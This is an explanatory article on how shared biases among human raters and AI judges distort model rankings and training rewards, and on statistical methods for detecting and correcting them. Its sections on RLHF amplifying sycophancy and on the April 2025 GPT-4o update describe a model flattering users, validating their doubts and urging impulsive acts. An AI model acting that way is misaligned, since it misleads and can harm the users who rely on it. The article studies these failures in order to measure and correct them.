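If two answers would otherwise split the votes evenly, 19 percent higher odds give one of them 54 percent, so no single feature changes many votes. But the advantages in the middle column add up. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text, headers, lists and emoji than its rival has a total advantage of 0.36 on the log-odds scale, close to the 0.4 in the example above.

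Most of the estimates shrink when the model includes other features, because long answers tend to have more of every feature. The estimates for bold text and varied vocabulary shrink least. Vocabulary variety is measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, so it hardly depends on answer length. A voter has to read an answer to notice its varied vocabulary, but not to notice bold text.

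Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. With only formatting features in the statistical model, bold text raised the odds by 30.1 percent when people voted after one question, but by 7.4 percent when they had asked more. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles a follow-up. But people choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

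### Whether an adjusted ranking is more accurate

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. compar:IA's live site adjusts for length and formatting. In July 2026, that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

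These changes look like improvements to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model, so the researchers compared the rankings with capability tests that don't use votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many such tests and covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the compar:IA ranking fell from 0.72 before adjustment to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after adjustment for everything.

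Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with the other six capability measures, although none of the seven drops was clearly distinguishable from chance. The adjusted ranking therefore doesn't seem to measure capability better, at least for the models with scores. The comparison leaves out the most striking cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which had no scores on the index. Capability tests are also an imperfect standard here, because many cover mathematics, science or programming, and a model can be good at those but poor at writing a letter in French.

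The adjustment can go wrong because good content and formatting often occur together. Suppose voters don't care about bold text but value practical advice, and each extra piece of advice adds 0.1 to a model's score and comes with a bold heading. The formula will attribute the 0.1 to the heading. A model that gives four more pieces of advice than its rivals will then lose 0.4 from its adjusted score, even though voters preferred it for the advice.

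Voters would cast the same votes if they cared only about the headings, and the adjustment would then be right. On compar:IA, models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), as both explanations predict. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by changing the formatting and keeping the words the same.

A third possibility is that the formatting itself helps. The researchers cite a review of 103 studies in which people learned more from material with cues such as headings and emphasis. If bold text helps a reader find the main point, rewarding it is not a mistake, even for someone who cares only about usefulness. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, since the gap between them shows how much a model's position depends on presentation.

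### Raters who have to give reasons

Human raters do not always prefer longer answers. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared how 15 models played characters in social situations. At least three people judged each comparison, for a total of 17,676 votes. The longer answer won only 51 percent of the time, and the median winner was three tokens longer than the loser (a token is a word or part of one).

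The characters' replies were only one to three sentences long and had no rich formatting, so they could not differ much in presentation. Annotators also followed detailed criteria and had to explain every choice by pointing to something specific in the reply, not just calling it "clearer". Wang and colleagues think this combination kept length from influencing the annotators' choices, but they changed all the conditions at once, so nobody can tell which ones worked.

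The contrast with compar:IA is also smaller than it looks. If nothing else differed, an 8.3 percent increase in the odds per standard deviation would make the longer answer win only about 51.6 percent of votes. Long answers gain more than this on compar:IA because they also tend to have more headings and bold text. And raters who prefer length may still choose the longer answer only about half the time if the better models in a study happen to write shorter answers.

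Written criteria can replace one shared bias with another. Wang and colleagues told annotators to reject a compromise that makes a character look weak and causes trouble later. Anyone who thinks this rule is too harsh will see the same error in every annotator's votes, however carefully the annotators reasoned. The trained annotators also showed a simpler bias toward the second answer, choosing it 43.6 percent of the time and the first 39.2 percent. They judged the remaining pairs equally good or equally poor.

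### When three raters stand for everyone

Biases that raters do not share can also make a ranking wrong. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own test, in which eight AI systems summarised sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each scored every system on 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

The usual analysis averages the three scores and tests whether one system beats another consistently across the sentences. It found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead tested whether the differences would hold for other raters, none did.

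Both analyses divide the variation between systems, 11.85, by a measure of chance variation, but they measure chance differently. One uses the leftover variation from one rating to another, 0.64, which gives a ratio of 18.6 and an extremely significant result. The other uses the variation from raters' disagreement about which systems were better, 20.25. That gives a ratio of only 0.59, which means the systems differed less than one would expect from three people's personal tastes alone.

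Rating more sentences cannot fix this, because a rater who likes one system's style will keep favoring it. Individual tastes average out only with more raters. Removing one rater put Claude 3 Haiku first, and removing another put it last. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with three, no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be too few, because the calculation appears to treat the observed gaps between systems as real. The test also doesn't prove that the systems are equally good, since three raters could miss a fairly large difference.

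The original ranking mostly followed the number of emojis in each system's answers, which explained 79 percent of the variation between systems' average scores. The gap between the best and worst systems was 0.34 points, about as much as two extra emojis added to a score. When the researchers compared only answers with equal numbers of emojis, the new order was almost unrelated to the old one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth to first.

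The apparent shared preference for more emojis came mainly from one rater. An extra emoji added 0.33 points to that rater's score and 0.09 to another's, and made no clear difference to the third's. With only three raters, the average cannot show whether a preference is widespread or belongs to one person. Compar:IA has far more votes, but its data don't identify the voters, so nobody can check how many people voted.

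### How training finds the error

The models' existing behavior limits how much a shared error can distort a ranking. But training changes that behavior by producing more of any feature that raises the reward.

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers vary equally and independently in quality and in some feature that raters wrongly reward. With enough ratings, the reward model's score is the sum of quality and that feature.

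Suppose we select the highest-scoring of 16 outputs, and scores follow a bell curve. If the score measured only quality, the selected output would on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in quality. If the score also includes an independent error that varies as much as quality does, its standard deviation is √2 times as large, so the highest score is on average 1.77 × √2, or 2.50, above the mean in the same units. On average, half of this is quality and half is error, so selection gains 1.25 of each.

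| Answers to choose from | Quality gained without the error | Quality gained with it | Error gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Selection still gives users better answers than they would get without any ratings, which supports the aggregation view. But the shared error removes 29 percent of the possible gain, and the answers become steadily more biased as developers select more strongly. The developer sees a score of 2.50 and may assume that all of it reflects quality.

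If the shared error favors weaker answers so much that they score higher than better ones, choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger set yields a worse answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a particular shared error, raters' liking for answers that agree with the user. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and ask when training will make a model endorse it more often. RLHF usually rewards high scores but penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal solution to this trade-off is

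new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where β is how hard the training pushes towards reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the user, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers and over corrections. Then

change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

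Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer's reward is 0.4 higher. If all agreeing answers share one reward and all corrections share the lower one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.4β).

| Training pressure (β) | Agreement if it starts at 1% | Agreement if it starts at 20% |
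|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 7% | 65% |
| 10 | 36% | 93% |

Training on ratings can turn raters' modest leaning toward a false belief into a strong tendency in the model. The effect depends on the model's answers before training, because this kind of training can only reweight answers the model already gives. If the model almost never endorses the false belief, there is little to amplify unless the training pressure is very strong.

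When optimization pressure (β) is weak, training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0 and 10% get 5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.5, and at β = 0.1 training makes the model agree less. At β = 1 the few answers that score 5 outweigh the rest and training makes the model agree more, although a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect it to agree less.

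The formula describes an ideal solution that real training only approximates. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that higher rewards for agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every setup tested. The result doesn't depend on why agreeing answers score higher, so it applies equally to errors that the reward model itself adds.

Reward models add errors of their own. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, collected Chatbot Arena votes that went against what style would predict. On average, five reward models picked the voter's choice only 33 percent of the time, so they often followed style where people had not.

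Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the scores of one of these reward models. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words on average, while another AI model's rating of their quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, barely rose, from 4.24 to 4.29. When the researchers reduced the reward model's bias toward surface features and trained again, the answers averaged 285 words and quality reached 4.53. The same correction shortened a second language model's answers but left their quality unchanged. The error in the reward therefore made both models' answers longer but held back quality in only one. The AI judge may also have its own biases, and some of the extra length probably came from the reward model rather than from the people who rated its training data.

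### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this kind began on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

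OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong with the update. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

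OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users tend to rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in the test, and a larger test would have shown the same result with more certainty.

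Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' favourable reaction instead, which it later called the wrong decision. The experts were few and had no numerical evidence, but they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, so their judgement did not depend on the users' approval.

A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction. Someone can enjoy a reply that encourages an impulsive decision and regret the decision a week later. So even if the test measured its target correctly on the preference view, because users really did like the new version, it could not detect later regret.

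OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own early assessment. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI says can worsen sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI's account includes no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs ratings, so readers can't tell from it how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

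## Finding and correcting shared error

Suppose 90 of 100 raters say that answer A is more accurate than answer B. A may be more accurate, and the raters may be right 90 percent of the time. Or B may be more accurate, and A's confident tone may have cut the raters' accuracy to 10 percent. The votes look the same in both cases, and adding more raters would not show which case is true because they would split the same way.

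The probability that A is better therefore depends on how often cues mislead raters. Suppose A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, and a cue misleads raters this badly on one item in ten. The chance that A is better and no cue misled raters is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent, and the chance that B is better and a cue did mislead them is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent. Only these two cases fit the votes, so the probability that A is better is 45/50, or 90 percent. If cues mislead raters on three items in ten, the probability is 70 percent, and more votes would not change either figure.

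Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that someone who sees only a panel's unanimous verdict can't tell whether the whole panel is right or wrong. Any method for finding or correcting shared error needs new information or an assumption in addition to the votes.

Votes can show that raters' judgments are not independent, given an assumption about the raters' accuracy. If 20 independent raters are each right 90 percent of the time, 61 percent of items will have at least two raters on each side. If a real panel splits like this on only 30 percent of items, its members may be responding to the same cues. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit" only after accounting for easy questions and differences in ability, which also reduce disagreement. A deficit is evidence of dependence, but it does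 not show whether the shared influence made raters more accurate.

### Checking some of the answers

The most direct remedy is to include items whose correct answers are known. If a panel's majority is wrong on 30 of 200 such items, its error rate is about 15 percent, with a margin of error of about five points. This margin narrows with more items with known answers, but not with more raters.

Developers can also use items with known answers to measure how reliable agreement is. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine AI judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. On items where at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9 percent of the time. A developer with these figures would treat a unanimous verdict as about 91 percent likely to be right, but still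 wouldn't know which unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Estimating a panel's error rate from checked items assumes that those items resemble the rest. They may be easier, because raters are likely to get an item right when its answer is quick to establish. The panel's error rate on the other items would then be higher than the estimate.

Another option is to have experts, or ordinary raters with more time, score a random sample of the items and use the difference to correct the rest. Suppose a crowd gives 10,000 answers an average of 70 points, and experts score 400 of them. On those 400, the crowd's average is 71 and the experts' is 62. Then

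corrected average = crowd's average on all answers + (experts' average − crowd's average on the sample) = 70 + (62 − 71) = 61

The crowd's scores still save the experts some work. Suppose the experts score 400 answers, and the difference between the crowd's score and the experts' score has a standard deviation of 15 points across answers. The corrected average then has a standard error of about 15/√400, or 0.75 points. If the experts' own scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, their 400 scores alone would give a standard error of 1 point, and they would have to score about 700 answers to reduce it to 0.75. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference when a model replaces the crowd.

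*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the cheap ratings come from an AI judge no more capable than the model it judges, such a correction can at most halve the number of correct answers needed.

The correction assumes that the experts are right on average, so any error they share remains. It also corrects only the average, and individual scores may still be wrong. For example, the crowd may be 30 points too generous to one answer and 10 points too harsh to another. If a new model writes in a different style, the old nine-point correction may no longer apply.

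### Changing one feature or repeating the question

Researchers can use controlled edits, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, to measure how much raters value one feature. If raters choose a version with bold text over an otherwise identical one 60 percent of the time, bold text adds about 0.4 to the log-odds of a response being chosen. Researchers can then subtract 0.4 from the advantage of a model that formats its responses heavily, without removing credit for its advice.

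This method assumes that the edit leaves the target unchanged. For bold text, that is reasonable if the target is accuracy but less so if it is usefulness, since bold text may itself be useful. Length is harder to test because it is difficult to lengthen an answer without adding information. Researchers can also only test features they have thought of.

Asking the same people the same question again measures random error, but a shared error will usually appear both times. To reveal it, researchers have to change something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt. They must then assume that both versions deserve the same rating, which was doubtful for the two prompts about reactor safety.

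A second opinion can also add little. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, examined repeated judgements on LLMBar, a benchmark for testing language models as judges. On its deliberately misleading items, later judgements supported a correct first choice 68.8 percent of the time and an incorrect one 68.5 percent of the time. Each supporting judgement therefore multiplies the odds that the first choice is right by only 68.8/68.5, or 1.004.

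In another collection, later judgements were more informative, supporting correct labels 17 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. They could help detect likely mistakes, but new labels from the same process had a higher error rate than the original labels, so Yang and colleagues could not use them to make a clear improvement.

### Asking raters to predict the vote

If some raters see through a misleading cue, they may also expect to be outnumbered. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this knowledge in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

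One example uses two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Many people say yes to the first because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. The correct answer to the second is yes. Prelec and colleagues construct idealised versions of the two questions that produce identical votes and confidence.

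| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes (%) | 67 | 67 |
| Average confidence of yes voters (%) | 67 | 67 |
| Average confidence of no voters (%) | 83 | 83 |
| Average prediction of the yes vote (%) | 81 | 42 |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Weighting the votes by confidence cannot give the right answer to both questions, because the votes and confidence are the same for both. The predictions differ because of what people know about the alternatives. In the Philadelphia example, they know about 95 percent would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67 percent if it were not. They aren't sure which is true, so their predictions fall between those figures and average 81 percent. The actual yes vote is lower, at 67 percent, so "no" is surprisingly popular. For Columbia, people expect 67 percent to vote yes if it is the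 capital and 17 percent if it is not. Their predictions average 42 percent, and the actual yes vote is higher, so "yes" is surprisingly popular.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and found that it made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, Mechanical Turk workers predicted a vote share between 40 and 60 percent on most items, and predictions that close to an even split seldom change the majority's verdict.

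The art study shows how a reasonable belief can become a shared error. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Counting votes gave too much weight to the knowledge that expensive works are rare, because every professional had already used it. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

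A developer could apply the method to accuracy ratings by asking raters which answer is more accurate and what share of other raters will choose each one. If 65 percent choose the confident answer but raters predicted 80 percent on average, the method picks the other answer. This works only if enough raters have evidence against the confident answer and raters can predict fairly well how others will vote. If every rater believes the same myth, the method won't correct it. Raters also have to answer honestly, since a rater could help a favourite answer win by predicting few votes for it.

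The method is harder to use for rankings. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that the original version would require a prediction for every possible order, which means 120 predictions for five models. The method also makes little sense on the preference view. If 60 percent of people prefer a gentle comment on a poem but everyone expected 70 percent to, the method would pick the blunt comment even though most people prefer the gentle one.

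### Corrections from polling

Pollsters can use past elections as known answers. Chooi used the average data defect correlation from the 2016 Cooperative Election Study to correct the study's 2024 estimates.

corrected share = raw share − 2016 correlation × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here f is the estimated share of voters in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. In Texas, the sample covered about 0.037 percent of voters. The formula would add about 12 percentage points to Trump's share there, using Meng's 2016 correlation of −0.0045 and a σ of 0.5. Across the states, Chooi's correction reduced the root mean square error from 13 percentage points to 5.

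The correction worked because the bias in 2024 was similar to the bias in 2016, as Chooi acknowledges. If the 2024 bias had been half as strong, the correction for Texas would have overshot by about six points. If it had reversed, the correction would have doubled the error. Chooi also started with unweighted data, so the test doesn't show that the correction would improve a poll after ordinary weighting.

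A developer who applied last year's correction to this year's ratings would face the same risk. Raters' bias towards confident answers might stay the same, but it would affect a new model's score differently if that model expressed more uncertainty.

Randomisation can provide current information about who responds. Chooi notes that Bailey (2024) estimated data defect correlations in an Ipsos poll with "randomized response instruments". An instrument here is something researchers assign at random that changes whether people respond but not what they think. Despite their name, these instruments do not hide individual answers as dice or list experiments do.

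Suppose researchers invite two random groups of 1,000 people each, one with a single email and the other with repeated calls and a payment. In the first group, 100 people respond and 44 of them support a candidate. In the second, 400 respond and 192 of them support her. If everyone who answers the email would also respond to the calls and payment, the stronger invitation brought in about 300 extra people, of whom about 148 support her. That is 49 percent, compared with 44 percent among those who answered the email.

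The other 600 people never responded, so the researchers need an assumption about them. If they resemble the 300 reluctant respondents, the candidate's overall support is about 49 percent. The method also assumes that the calls and payment don't change anyone's answer. Developers could do the same by asking a random group of users for feedback more persistently and comparing the results with those from the ordinary button.

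One can also assume nothing about people who don't respond. If 2 percent of people answer a poll and half of them support a candidate, her known supporters are 1 percent of the population. The 98 percent who didn't answer could all oppose her or all support her, so her true support is between 1 and 99 percent. Chooi reports that Dominitz and Manski (2024) allow for this uncertainty and put the error of one poll at about 49 percent, compared with the reported figure of roughly 3 percent.

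These worst-case bounds are too wide to predict an election, but they show how much of a poll's apparent precision comes from assumptions. If researchers assume that support among nonrespondents is within ten points of support among respondents, the range narrows to between about 40 and 60 percent, and readers can decide whether that assumption is reasonable. In the feedback button example, 150 of 10,000 users pressed the button and 100 of them approved, so the approval rate among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 1 to 99.5 percent.

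### Statistical models of raters' errors

Other methods look for patterns in many ratings without using an answer key. Dawid and Skene published the best known of them in 1979. It starts by treating the majority answers as correct and estimates each rater's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. For a choice between A and B,

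odds that A is better = prior odds × product over all raters of [P(rater's vote if A is better) / P(rater's vote if B is better)]

Suppose a rater who is right 90 percent of the time chooses A, and two who are right 60 percent of the time choose B. With even prior odds, the posterior odds are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1 in favour of A, so the more accurate rater outweighs the other two.

Multiplying the votes' probabilities assumes that raters err independently given the correct answer. If they don't, the method can give more weight to the less accurate raters. Suppose three raters always choose the more confident answer, which is right 70 percent of the time, while two others check the facts independently and are right 90 percent of the time. The first three always agree, so they form the majority. The method will estimate their accuracy at 100 percent and the fact-checkers' at only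 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 percent. Its final answers will be right 70 percent of the time, less often than either fact-checker's.

The method also requires assuming that raters are usually right. The observed votes would be just as likely if every correct answer were switched between A and B and every rater's accuracy changed from 90 to 10 percent. Starting with the majority answers selects the explanation in which raters are usually right.

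*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) drops the independence assumption. It uses the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, to describe how judges' votes depend on one another.

P(votes given the truth) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. hⱼ describes that judge's own tendency to vote yes, which depends on the truth. Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together for reasons the truth does not explain. Agreement between two closely linked judges therefore counts for less than agreement between two unrelated ones. In a more flexible version, W also depends on the truth, so the pattern of agreement can also be evidence about the truth.

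The researchers tested the method with ten language models on three tasks. The models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. The table gives the percentage of items each method got right.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same W throughout | Ising model, W depends on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
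| Relevance | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Toxicity | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

The method achieved these large gains without using the correct answers. However, a developer would need some checked items to know whether the model had separated accurate answers from inaccurate ones or had picked up some other difference, such as that between confident and hesitant answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend testing such models on a small labelled set. For toxicity, the answer key came from human annotators, so the test could not detect a mistake that most of them shared.

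*CARE* (2026) uses a related approach, treating the scores of several AI judges as a mixture of quality and other hidden factors that affect many judges at once. It can show which of those factors correlate with length, style or readability, and a developer can then test those features using edited answers.

Yang and colleagues' method, JABER, is designed to decide when to stop collecting opinions and look for better evidence. It considers two explanations for repeated agreement, that the label is right or that it is wrong and a shared bias supports it. Suppose a label initially has a 70 percent chance of being right, there is a 20 percent chance of bias, and a biased check supports a wrong label as often as an unbiased check supports a right one. If the label is actually wrong and the bias is present, then after many checks JABER's estimate of the chance that the label is right settles at

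(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 90 percent

The checks cannot distinguish a right label without bias from a wrong label with bias, so the estimate stays short of certainty. In the second case, an analyst who treated the checks as independent would become almost certain that the wrong label was right.

The researchers tested JABER on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with the wrong label. The AI models that made the cheaper checks were given background notes that could be misleading. One note gave *The Hobbit*'s publication date as 22 September 1937 instead of 21 September, and both cheaper checks supported the wrong label. JABER then used another AI model, which looked up the evidence itself without being given the note and corrected the label.

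JABER got all 40 claims right, while a version that assumed the checks were independent got 39. That difference is too small to show that JABER is more accurate, and a sequence of checks fixed in advance did equally well. JABER also needs estimates of how reliable each check is and how strongly bias affects it. The researchers obtained these estimates from 16 other claims.

### Panels of different judges

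Recruiting raters whose errors differ in the first place would be better. Reducing the average correlation among nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective sample size from 2.2 to 3.5. This remedy assumes that raters who differ in some visible way, such as profession or country, also make different mistakes. For AI judges, the obvious choice is models from different companies.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. On all three, the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. On a fourth task, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two AI answers, and their choices were compared with a fixed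 answer key.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel majority right (%) | Best single judge right (%) | Prediction for independent judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The panel did much worse than independent judges would have, and it never clearly beat its best member. The comparison with the best member is slightly unfair, because a developer without an answer key would not know which judge was best. But it shows that adding eight other judges did not protect against shared mistakes. On the first task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

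Using judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective sample size from 2.18 to 1.93. About a third of that drop came from having fewer judges, and the rest came from the better models' tendency to fail on the same items.

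Changing the wording of the instructions or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72 to 69 percent.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes did not help much either. On the first task, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. Weighting judges by their accuracy on items with known answers brought the figure to 72.2 percent. A method that also used the correlations between judges gave unstable results, clearly improving accuracy on RewardBench but lowering it on AlphaNLI.

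Balasubramanian and colleagues may have found large gains where this study did not because the two used different tasks and methods. Most of the methods that failed here ignore correlations, whereas the Ising model is designed to model them. A majority vote can also perform badly because most judges lean the same way, for instance by accepting too many summaries. A model can correct this if the votes still contain useful information. If all the judges miss an error and vote exactly as they would on a correct answer, no way of combining their votes will find it.

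Human panels looked better in the same study, where ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the first three tasks. But the study drew their labels at random from each item's 100 human answers, which also supplied the answer key. If most people were wrong about an item, the study counted them as right. The estimate shows that people disagree with their own majority less predictably than the models do, but it doesn't measure errors that most people share.

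### What to report with an average

The usual margin of error describes only random error, so a published average should give readers enough information to judge the remaining error. The example below is for an imaginary comparison of two models' accuracy.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and exact question | Accuracy: "Which answer has fewer factual errors?" |
| Result and usual margin | Model A won 58 percent of 20,000 votes, ±0.7 points if votes are independent |
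| Raters and nonresponse | 900 volunteers voted, out of 40,000 visitors who saw the question |
| Amount of repetition | 2,000 items, with ten votes on each |
| Dependence between raters | Correlation of errors on checked items, and the resulting effective sample size |
| Errors on checked items | The majority was wrong on 30 of 200, and chose the more formatted answer in 24 of those |
| Effect of one feature | Raters chose the bold version of otherwise identical answers 60 percent of the time |

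The last two rows make it doubtful that Model A is more accurate, which a reader would conclude from the first two rows alone. If Model A uses much more bold text, raters' liking for bold could produce a 60–40 win between equally accurate models, so a 58 percent share would not be evidence that Model A is more accurate. The low response rate also matters if the question is what all visitors think.

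Balasubramanian and colleagues call for evaluators to report the dependence between AI judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* recommends caution when the effective sample size is less than half the number of judges. By that rule, two of its three human panels would also need caution. The effective sample size is not enough by itself, because an error that is the same on every item does not affect the correlation. Evaluators should therefore also report the average error on checked items and whether it differs between the models.

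When ratings are meant to measure a preference, there may be no correct answers to check them against. The report can instead give the full distribution of ratings, the results for different groups, and how often the same people changed their choice when asked again or given more facts.
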